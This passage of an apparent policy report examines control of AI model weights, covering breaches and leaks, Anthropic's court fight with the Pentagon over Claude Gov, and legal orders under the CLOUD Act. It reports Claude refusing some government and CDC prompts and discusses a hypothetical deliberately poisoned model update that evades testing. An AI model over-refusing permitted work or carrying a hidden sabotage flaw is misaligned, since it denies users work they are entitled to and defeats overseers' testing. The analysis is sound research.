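Withdrawal also depends on someone warning the customer. Uber cut its connections to Fireworks as soon as it heard about the breach, which had about the same effect as switching off an external key manager, but the intruder had read the files two days earlier. If Fireworks had told Uber on 6 October, Uber could have prevented the loss without any special encryption. Fireworks may not have known on the 6th that the intruder could reach Uber's data.

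An easier precaution is to limit where a credential works. Cursor has since tightened network restrictions, where possible, so that a stolen credential is useless outside its intended location. Similarly, a developer could accept a partner's requests for weights only if they come from the partner's own servers. This would stop a thief working from elsewhere, but not one already inside the partner's network.

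Cursor had made the storage area read-only, a sensible way to keep a partner from altering the files. That setting would not protect model weights from theft, which is the main danger, because a thief only needs to copy them.

### The cloud provider behind the serving partner

The 24 October intrusion involved the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines. Fireworks has not publicly named the provider, and its customers may never have heard of it. A customer could have checked Fireworks's own security carefully and still not known that this provider was a way in.

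The intruder on the development machines probably reached customer data in one of two ways. The machines may have stored copies of the data, perhaps for testing new features, or they may have held credentials for systems that stored it. Fireworks has not said which. Companies often protect development machines less strictly than the servers customers use, because engineers need freedom to experiment on them. If a development machine can read customers' files, an intruder who controls it can read them too.

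The same problem could arise with frontier weights. Suppose the developer of the one-terabyte model licenses it to a serving partner that rents machines from two cloud providers. The developer has a contract only with the partner, but staff at all three companies could have access to readable weights, and so could anyone who breaks into one of those companies. HYOK doesn't reveal this, because the key manager receives requests from the partner's approved account, and those requests may not show whose data center the machine is in.

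A developer can deal with part of this by contract, requiring the partner to name its cloud providers, ask before adding one, and keep the weights off development machines. Amazon Bedrock does not involve an extra company, since AWS runs the models on its own servers. Attested key release would be a stronger safeguard than a contract because it works the same way whoever owns the machine.

Fireworks has replaced the affected credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and tightened its network controls, according to 杨. It also moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading certain datasets themselves. These repairs are reasonable, but customers still rely on Fireworks to control access to whatever they store there.

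### The Mistral leak of January 2024

An earlier leak involved no break-in. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The files were quantised, meaning the weights had been rounded to save space. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes, but at about five bits each they fill roughly 44 gigabytes, which is small enough for a well-equipped hobbyist to run the model at home.

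People who tried the model soon suspected that it came from Mistral, a French AI developer, because its replies resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, Meta's open model, to start working quickly with a few customers.

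Mensch said the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its model. He did not explain how the watermark worked or whether it was how Mistral traced the leak to a particular customer. A watermark can identify the source of a leak if the developer puts a different mark in each customer's copy.

Mistral did not publicly demand that the files be removed. Instead, Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". Removal would have achieved little by then, because other users had already downloaded the model and started making their own versions. Mistral could be relaxed about the loss because the model was old, but a developer would have to take it more seriously if it lost its newest model or one that could help someone make a weapon.

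The employee and the Fireworks intruders call for different defences. Once Fireworks knew about the intruders, it could cancel the credentials they were using. It might also have detected them if they connected from an unusual place. The employee presumably had permission to use Mistral's model and worked from the customer's own systems, so there was nothing to cancel or notice until the files were public. Limits on how much data can leave, and a rule that two people must approve access, are more useful against such an employee.

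Employees are also easier to deter. They are known to their company and have jobs and contracts, so a watermark that points to the company makes them more likely to be identified. A criminal gang has less to fear, because the watermark would mainly show whose copy the gang had stolen.

Mistral's early-access customer seems to have had its own copy of the model. If Mistral had run the model itself and let the customer send prompts, the employee would have had no file to upload. A serving partner, however, needs the weights to run the model, so the developer has to trust the partner's staff or use hardware that prevents them from reading the weights.

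## Claude and OpenAI models on classified government networks: the developer gives up control

A military customer has good reason to object if a developer keeps the key to its model, because the developer could withdraw the key and stop the model in the middle of an operation. In 2026, the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, accused Anthropic of having this power over Claude. Anthropic swore that it did not, and the court cases that followed show in some detail what a developer gives up when its model runs on a classified network.

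### Two forbidden uses

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of Anthropic models for national security customers, in March 2025 and gets them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI selects a target and launches the strike.

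In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Days later, he formally did so under two statutes that let him exclude a supplier from certain defence work to prevent sabotage. He also ordered that the military keep access to Claude for up to six months while it moved to other suppliers.

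### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the Pentagon's risk analysis. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. In a declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would do so.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in sworn evidence. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, makes the same case. Their main points are:

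- Anthropic has "no back door or remote kill switch", and its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change or stop a running model.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.
- A deployed model is static, so it doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic cannot send it hidden updates.
- To update Claude, the Pentagon has to replace the whole model with a newly trained one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it is approved for use.

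This evidence is about access, but it also suggests who controls the keys. If the Pentagon's servers needed a key manager run by Anthropic, Anthropic could eventually shut the model down by withdrawing the key. Anthropic says it cannot shut the model down, which implies that it holds no key the servers need. An outside key manager would also be impractical on a network kept apart from the internet.

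The Pentagon replied that Anthropic could still affect Claude after delivery, partly through Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic did not deny that such engineers might work on a deployed model, but said that only the Pentagon could give them access and that the Pentagon would supervise their work. This is an exception to "no access", but the Pentagon can prevent it by keeping the engineers out.

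### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

The government soon changed its argument. In a second declaration a week later, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off and wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued that Anthropic might deliver a new version that it had deliberately "poisoned".

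This danger is more plausible because testers can try only a small share of the prompts a model will receive. Suppose a hidden flaw shows up in one of every 10 million prompts. Testers who try 100,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of finding it. The flaw would already be in the weights, so Anthropic's lack of access to the running model would not protect against it.

But the same is true of a model from any developer. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. Anthropic also pointed out that a saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's terms, and that changing the contract to "all lawful uses" would not make a poisoned model safer. Those are good answers to the claim that Anthropic was unusually dangerous, but a customer with full control of the machines still has to trust whoever trained the weights.

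### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access to deployed models and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the administration. She also found that a public disagreement over contract terms was not the kind of covert sabotage the statute was meant to prevent. The ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

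On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the case brought under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas gave two main reasons for treating Claude as a risk. First, Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Second, a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

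Neither reason requires a kill switch. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had already suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The wording of the two statutes may explain part of the difference. The statute before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the one before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The second wording is easier to apply to an American company that openly limits its product, though Anthropic argued that "manipulate" also implies something underhand.

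The judges also treated similar facts differently. Lin discussed a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice or even negligence. An Anthropic executive had also asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in the operation abroad, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin's more detailed account of both incidents makes them look like weak evidence of sabotage. They better support Katsas's narrower point that a customer can't be certain what a trained model will refuse.

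On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

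### What the developer has left

On its own service, Anthropic can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. On the Pentagon's systems it can do neither.

| Means of control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Claude refuses some harmful requests | Still works, though Anthropic trains these models to refuse less classified material |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes | Software records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the software cannot intervene |
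| Usage policy | Anthropic can back it with monitoring and suspension | A contract term only |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can suspend the model on its own service | Anthropic cannot stop a deployed model |

If a Pentagon office used Claude to search Americans' phone records in bulk, Anthropic would get no alert and have no logs to inspect. It might learn of the breach from a whistleblower or a news report, perhaps years later. It could then complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but the office could keep using the one it had.

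A contract still has some force. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove two sentences from Anthropic's terms, which suggests it didn't expect to ignore them. Government lawyers and contractors generally don't want to break written terms, and a partner that runs Claude for the Pentagon also wants to protect its own business with Anthropic. But a contract can be enforced only if somebody discovers the breach, and secrecy makes that less likely.

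Training is the only safeguard that remains when the weights are transferred, but it is a poor substitute for a usage policy because Claude receives only the prompt and any attached files. A request to match names across two lists looks much the same whether the names belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. Claude also can't determine whether a person will check its choice of target before a weapon fires. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse whenever it was unsure, Claude would refuse a lot of legitimate work, which is the behaviour the appeals court counted against Anthropic.

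Under the ruling, if a developer gives up control of its model and relies on training to limit its use, the government may treat that training as a supply chain risk. The developer could avoid this by training a military model that refuses almost nothing, but then only the contract would restrict what the government does with the model.

Refusing to supply the next version is a stronger threat because models go out of date quickly, but it is much weaker if a competitor will supply the customer instead. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI agreed to supply the military after the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

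In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" reportedly included in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was attacking a rival, so his opinion deserves some caution. Whether such a layer restrains the customer depends on who runs it. If the Pentagon can change or remove the software, OpenAI is relying on the contract too.

The customer can withdraw the model whenever it likes. In March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, but without access to the systems it cannot independently check that every copy of the weights has been removed.

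### The case for giving the government control, and the safety objection

The Pentagon's basic argument is about who commands the armed forces. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Commanders who build Claude into their planning need to know that it will work when they need it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the appeals court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

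That is a strong argument against a remote kill switch. A company's executives could misunderstand an operation they see only in part, and an enemy who broke into the company could also use the switch. It is a weaker argument against usage terms, which leave the machines running, though they can cause delay if the customer has to ask permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic denies seeking any role in operational decisions and says it offered contract language giving up any veto.

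The safety objection rests on the developer knowing its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill civilians or American troops, and that existing surveillance law does not account for what AI can do with large amounts of data. If Anthropic discovered a serious fault after delivery, it could warn the Pentagon but could not stop the model. OpenAI has a similar difficulty recalling a model from Microsoft, but on classified networks the developer also can't see how the customer is using the model.

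The Pentagon tests models itself and knows far more than Anthropic about weapons and the law of war. It has strong reason to stop using a model that endangers its own troops, but less reason to stop using one that works well for a purpose the developer considers abusive, such as mass surveillance. A key held by the developer would help there, but it would also give a private company the veto that the Pentagon objects to. An independent inspector with a security clearance and access to the logs might be better, because they could report a breach but not halt an operation.

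### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

OpenAI had already handed over weights on similar terms in 2025, when its o3 model was installed on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The weights were reportedly carried there by hand.

OpenAI had announced in January of that year that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, for scientists at Los Alamos and two other national laboratories. OpenAI said Microsoft would help with deployment. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a careful review of use cases and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. Los Alamos described the project as a way to use the models in national security research. These statements don't establish who holds the encryption keys or whether OpenAI can demand the weights back.

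The laboratory seems to have most of the control, because it operates the computer and its staff can reach the hardware. If Venado has no connection to OpenAI, OpenAI can't disable the model remotely, whatever its contract says. OpenAI's influence would come mainly from the cleared researchers, who might at least hear about a worrying project. Anthropic hasn't described anything quite like this for Claude Gov, although its cleared engineers could play a similar role if the Pentagon gave them access.

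A fixed copy also becomes outdated. Los Alamos has o3, but OpenAI now sells models several generations newer. The laboratory can keep running o3 for as long as its hardware lasts, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation to get a newer model.

### The threat to compel Anthropic

The government may be able to override a developer's refusal to cooperate. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders.

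According to the account of the meeting that Lin accepted, he threatened to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. In practice, that could have meant several things:

| Possible demand | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Supply Claude without the two limits | The Pentagon could have used its existing copies for any lawful purpose straight away, because the limits were only contractual |
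| Deliver future versions | Anthropic would have lost its power to refuse the next model |
| Retrain Claude to refuse less | The Pentagon would have gained control over the model's behaviour as well as its use |
| Hand over the weights | The Pentagon could have run or fine-tuned Claude without Anthropic or its partners |

The first two demands are the closest to the Act's normal use, since Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the government. But Anthropic could have argued that the government's right to have its orders filled first doesn't let it change the terms of sale. Retraining would have been harder to compel, because federal rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have said that it had never sold a version of Claude without its safety training.

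It is unclear whether the threat included the weights, because neither Lin's account of the meeting nor Anthropic's description of a threat to "commandeer" Claude mentions them. For Claude Gov, demanding the weights might have added little, because copies were already running on systems that Anthropic could not enter. The demand would have mattered more for a model Anthropic had not delivered, or if the Pentagon had wanted to do its own fine-tuning of Claude. The original Act included a separate power to requisition property, but that power lapsed in the 1950s. The government would have had to argue that its remaining powers to direct the supply of materials and services extend to weights, and no court has decided whether they do.

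Hegseth never carried out this threat. He chose the designation instead, which treated Claude as a danger, although the Act would have treated it as essential to national defence. Lin cited this contradiction as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. But President Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month transition. A developer deciding whether to withhold its next model from the government has to consider that the government may not accept the refusal.

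## The US CLOUD Act: who can be ordered to hand over weights or keys

The Defense Production Act is an unusual way to put pressure on a company, but prosecutors obtain data from cloud companies every day with warrants and subpoenas. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018 (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data), those orders cover data stored abroad. European governments often cite the CLOUD Act as a reason to keep sensitive data away from American providers. But as Bradshaw (2026) points out in *Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives*, choosing where data is stored and who holds the key doesn't determine whom a court can order to produce it.

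### What the Act requires

The CLOUD Act added Section 2713 to the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law. The section, printed in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies to companies that let users send and receive messages and to providers of "remote computing service", which means storing or processing data for the public over a network. A provider that receives a valid order must hand over communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

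Congress passed the Act to settle a dispute over data stored abroad. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give investigators in a drug case data it had stored on a server in Ireland. The case had reached the Supreme Court when the Act made it moot. The U.S. Department of Justice says in its white paper on the Act, *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), that Congress only clarified existing law. The department adds that the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, requires its more than 60 members to have a similar power.

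Under the CLOUD Act, a company can be ordered to hand over data it controls, even if someone else owns it. AWS could not refuse an order for Claude's weights just because they belong to Anthropic. If a foreign subsidiary holds the data, the court has to decide from the facts whether the company before it has enough control over that data.

The court also needs jurisdiction over the company. American companies clearly qualify, but foreign companies can too. The more business a foreign company has deliberately done in the United States, the more likely a court is to find jurisdiction.

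The type of order depends on the data, under section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*:

| Data | What the government needs |
|---|---|
| Messages that a communication service has stored for up to 180 days | A warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause that the account holds evidence of a specific crime |
| Contents that a remote computing service holds for a customer | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order if the government notifies the customer |
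| Other records about a customer | A warrant, or a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Name, address, payment details and similar information | A subpoena |

### Challenging an order

A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order, and the CLOUD Act created one new ground for doing so. To use it, the provider must file within 14 days and reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. The judge then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider would face and the importance of the evidence. The provider normally doesn't have to hand anything over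 while the court decides.

A provider can't use this ground when the developer is American. Anthropic is a US person, so AWS could not use it to resist an order for Claude's weights in a German data centre. If the developer is from a country without an agreement, the provider can still make the older argument that US courts should take account of foreign law, but the Act doesn't define the test for doing so. In either case, the developer depends on its provider to object in time.

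Executive agreements also let foreign police send orders straight to American providers instead of going through the US government. The United States signed agreements with the United Kingdom in 2019 and Australia in 2021. These orders must concern serious crime and a specific person or account, and they cannot target US persons. British police therefore could not use the UK agreement to demand an American developer's weights from AWS.

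### Do model weights count?

Congress wrote the 1986 law long before anyone stored AI models in a cloud, and no court is known to have decided whether it covers model weights. Coverage probably depends on why the provider has the weights.

The law applies most clearly when a developer rents storage and uploads a checkpoint. Federal law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any transfer of data, and section 2703 covers material that a remote computing service received electronically from a customer and holds on the customer's behalf. It also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, which fairly describes a model that a developer trained on rented machines with data it had uploaded.

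But section 2703 applies only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it for the customer, and has no permission to read it to provide other services. On Bedrock, AWS runs Claude to sell answers to its own customers, so it is doubtful that the weights there qualify. Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models are even less likely to qualify, because Microsoft has a licence to use them in its own products. A copy on the developer's own machines is not a customer's communication.

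Even if lawyers argue over these gaps, prosecutors could still obtain weights with an ordinary search warrant or grand jury subpoena, neither of which depends on the 1986 law. American courts have long used subpoenas to make companies produce their own documents from abroad.

A more serious limit is that a warrant requires probable cause that the data is evidence of a crime. In the most likely case, someone steals a model and keeps the copy in a cloud account, and prosecutors get a warrant for the account. They might also want a checkpoint to establish whether a company had broken export controls. A government that simply wanted to use Claude would lack probable cause, and would be more likely to try the Defense Production Act.

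European companies sometimes worry that American agencies will use the Act to collect trade secrets. The Justice Department says it does not use orders under the Act to take foreign companies' secrets for the benefit of American ones. That should somewhat reassure a developer such as Mistral, but trade secrets are not exempt from a genuine criminal investigation.

### Encrypted files, keys and new ways in

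The Justice Department calls the CLOUD Act "encryption neutral". The Act gives prosecutors no new power to make a provider decrypt data. It also doesn't stop providers from helping with decryption, or other countries from requiring it under their own laws. A provider's duty to decrypt must therefore come from another law, and it depends on what the government asks for.

The simplest thing to demand is the encrypted file, but the government cannot read it unless someone unwraps the data key.

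The government can also demand a key that the company already has. In early 2025, the FBI served Microsoft with a search warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops, according to Forbes' *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data Exposing Major Privacy Flaw* (2026). Investigators in Guam suspected fraud in a Covid unemployment programme. The laptops used BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. Microsoft had the keys because Windows encourages users to back them up to their Microsoft accounts.

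Microsoft gave the FBI the BitLocker keys. It says it gets about 20 such requests a year and often can't help, because the user never uploaded the key (CyberInsider's *Microsoft quietly gave FBI access to BitLocker encryption keys*). The keys mattered, as a forensic expert at another federal agency had said in a 2025 court document that the agency had no tools to break into BitLocker-encrypted devices, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears*.

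The Guam case shows how an ordinary warrant can defeat strong encryption when a company keeps a spare key, though it concerned laptops rather than cloud storage and didn't depend on the CLOUD Act. A cloud provider can't hand over a wrapping key from its key management service (KMS) as easily, but the government doesn't need that key if the provider can use it to produce the readable file.

One key may also protect much more than an order covers. In 2013, a court ordered Lavabit, a small email service, to hand over the key that protected all its users' traffic, although the investigation was about one account. The owner closed the service. An appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against Lavabit because the company had raised its main arguments too late, and did not decide whether the demand was lawful. A developer that uses the same wrapping key for several models could likewise be ordered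 to hand over a key that protects more than the model under investigation.

The most disputed demands are those that require a company to create access it doesn't already have. In 2016, a federal court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. A judge in New York rejected a similar request the same month, and no appeals court settled the question. A similar order for model weights might require a cloud provider to override the customer's permissions in its key management service (KMS), or to copy the readable weights from a running server's memory.

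### The same order in four cases

Suppose a federal court issues a warrant for the one-terabyte checkpoint, which the developer has stored in Frankfurt with an American cloud provider. Assume that weights count as data under the Act and that the checkpoint is evidence of a crime.

| Who has the key | What the provider can hand over | What the government does next |
|---|---|---|
| The provider (provider-managed key) | Readable weights | Nothing, because it has what it wanted |
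| The provider and the developer (bring your own key, or BYOK) | The encrypted checkpoint, and readable weights if the provider can use its copy of the key | If the provider says it cannot, asks the court to order it to |
| A European developer (hold your own key, or HYOK) | The encrypted checkpoint | Asks European authorities for help, or serves the developer if a US court has jurisdiction |
| A US developer (HYOK) | The encrypted checkpoint | Serves an order on the developer |

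How well BYOK protects the weights depends on whether the provider can use the key without the developer's permission. AWS says that the developer's policies alone control the key's use. If so, a court would have to order AWS to change its own system, which would raise the same unsettled question as the Apple case. If a provider can bypass the developer's policies, BYOK protects the weights no better than a provider-managed key.

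The developer could disable its key when it heard about the order, but it might not hear in time, because a judge can forbid the provider from telling the developer, generally for up to a year under Justice Department policy. A developer that disabled a key to defeat a warrant it knew about would also risk prosecution for obstruction.

With hold-your-own-key (HYOK) encryption, the external key manager can reject the cloud provider's request to use the key. Google's requests include a reason code, so a customer can set a rule in advance for requests prompted by legal demands.

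This gives a European developer real protection. The US government could ask the German authorities for help under a legal assistance treaty, but that can take many months, and the authorities would apply German law. It could also serve an order on the developer directly, and a developer with an office and many customers in America might struggle to argue that US courts have no power over it. The protection covers only stored copies, so the government could ask for the readable weights on any ordinary server running the model.

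If a US developer holds its own key (HYOK), the order goes to the developer instead of the cloud provider, but US law still reaches the weights. The developer controls the key manager, so it can't avoid the order by putting the hardware in Switzerland. It probably also has other copies of the weights, so prosecutors may not need the key. The developer couldn't plead the right against self-incrimination either, because American courts don't extend that right to companies.

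HYOK is still useful to a US developer that wants to know about orders and contest them. With a provider-managed key, the provider could hand over the weights under a secrecy order, and the developer might not find out until a year later. HYOK means the government has to go to the developer, whose lawyers can argue that the demand is too broad. This benefit is limited because the Justice Department already advises prosecutors to seek data from the business that owns it when this is practical and won't harm the investigation.

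### What the providers have said under oath

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without French approval. The question concerned data that Microsoft holds through UGAP, which buys services for French schools, town halls and other public bodies (heise online's *Not sovereign*).

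Carniaux said he couldn't guarantee it, though he added that it had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* also quotes him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". He was only describing the law, and any American provider with a readable copy of the data would have to give the same answer, though PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* treats his as a turning point in Europe's debate.

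Eleven months later, Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of a separate National Assembly inquiry, asked Microsoft, AWS and Google whether they would have to hand over French data if a US judge upheld an order after all appeals were exhausted. She asked several times, according to the official record (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that legal challenges and technical limits made disclosure almost impossible. She said Microsoft cannot supply readable data when the customer keeps the key in its own vault. Arnaud David of AWS said the situation had never arisen. Only Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said plainly that his company obeys judges wherever it operates, even if the material it hands over is unusable. Because the others did not answer yes or no, Chatelain concluded that their answer was yes.

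The companies also gave some figures:

| Company | What its representative said under oath | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It has never disclosed data from European public administrations, and has had one case involving a private company in three years | What data it disclosed, and in which country |
| AWS | No request has led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States | How it can publish an exact figure that includes secret orders |
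| Google | It receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers 80% of them | How many, if any, were American orders for business customers' data |

Google's figure seems to count mainly requests from French authorities, so it can't be compared with the others. The Microsoft and AWS figures suggest that American orders rarely lead providers to hand over European business data. They are weak evidence about model weights, which investigators have had less reason to request.

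Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, doubted that companies could give exact totals when some orders are secret. David replied that the AWS statement covered every type of request. Latombe also said that Microsoft had dismissed Carniaux within days of his Senate testimony. De Bilbao denied that the testimony had anything to do with Carniaux's departure.

De Bilbao also told the inquiry that Microsoft does not hand over its customers' encryption keys, four months after Forbes reported that the company had given BitLocker keys to the FBI. Her statement was wrong as a general claim, though she may have meant only the keys that businesses use in Microsoft's cloud.

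### European sovereign clouds

A "sovereign cloud" is meant to keep a customer's data and services under local control. Sovereign clouds sold in Europe vary considerably in how separate they are from the United States.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. It is physically separate from the rest of AWS, and only European staff handle daily operations, technical support and access to the data centres. AWS says nobody outside the EU has operational control and that the cloud could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world, but Amazon still owns the service.

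France's SecNumCloud certification is stricter. Geraud de Lescazes told the National Assembly that Google, with its American nationality and capital, could not qualify. Google instead supplies technology to S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls. Google has an observer on S3NS's board with no vote or veto. S3NS received the certification in December 2025 for three years. Orange and Capgemini set up a similar company, Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology. De Bilbao said Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it.

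| What is separate | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | An American manager cannot simply log in and copy the data, and European employees may refuse an instruction that breaks EU law | The parent company can still give instructions or replace the managers |
| Ownership | The US supplier has no subsidiary through which to obtain the data | US courts may have jurisdiction over a European owner with American business |
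| Keys | The cloud operator can hand over only encrypted files | Readable weights are in memory while the model runs |

Staffing alone is therefore weak protection against a US order. A court could find that Amazon controls its European subsidiary's data, even if Amazon's own engineers can't reach it today. AWS mainly replies that its Nitro servers leave it with nothing readable to hand over. That is a reasonable answer for a customer who trusts the design, but it is less convincing if the court orders AWS to change the design, since AWS writes the software.

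Separate ownership makes a bigger difference. If a US court ordered Google to produce a French hospital's records from S3NS, Google could say it neither possessed nor controlled them. Google could in principle hide code in a software update to extract the records, but that would go well beyond disclosing data it holds. Thales also does business in the United States, so a prosecutor might try to serve it instead.

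Hosting on S3NS would do little to protect a US developer's weights from US orders. If Anthropic put Claude there, US prosecutors who wanted the weights could still go to Anthropic. The French hospital's prompts would be safer from US orders, but Anthropic would have placed a copy of its weights within reach of French courts. A European developer could benefit much more, because no American firm owns the company that would hold its weights. The developer would still need to keep the keys itself if it was worried about French orders.

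Sovereign clouds also can't guarantee access to American models. Holding the key in Europe would not have obliged Anthropic to keep supplying Claude Fable 5 after the US export control order of June 2026.

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, with four levels of sovereignty for public-sector cloud services. American companies can't meet its standards while the CLOUD Act applies to them, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). In *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (2026), Jordan Heiber of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that excluding American firms would damage the partnership that transatlantic security depends on.

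In a cable dated 23 November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to answer foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026). He warned that the French certification and the EU proposal could shut American firms out of some government contracts, according to Kasanmascheff's *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access* (2026).

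Defenders of the Act rightly say that other countries claim similar powers. The EU's e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023, lets authorities in one member state order a provider to produce data wherever it is stored. But a French ministry still has reason to prefer French courts, because it cares which government can give the order and has more influence over its own.

### Secret intelligence orders and the UK's order to Apple

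US intelligence agencies have a separate power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, whose renewal Congress was debating in May 2026. It lets them require providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target. In 2024, Congress extended the law to more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which could include data centre operators. The agencies cannot target an American developer under section 702. They might target a European one if they thought its data contained foreign intelligence, though it is unclear whether a stored checkpoint would count as a communication. HYOK would protect the stored copy, but the law also requires providers to give all the help needed to collect the data. Outsiders can't tell how often the agencies use this power. Google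 told the French inquiry that US law lets it publish only a range, such as 0 to 500 requests. De Bilbao said Microsoft had successfully challenged one such order in a US federal court.

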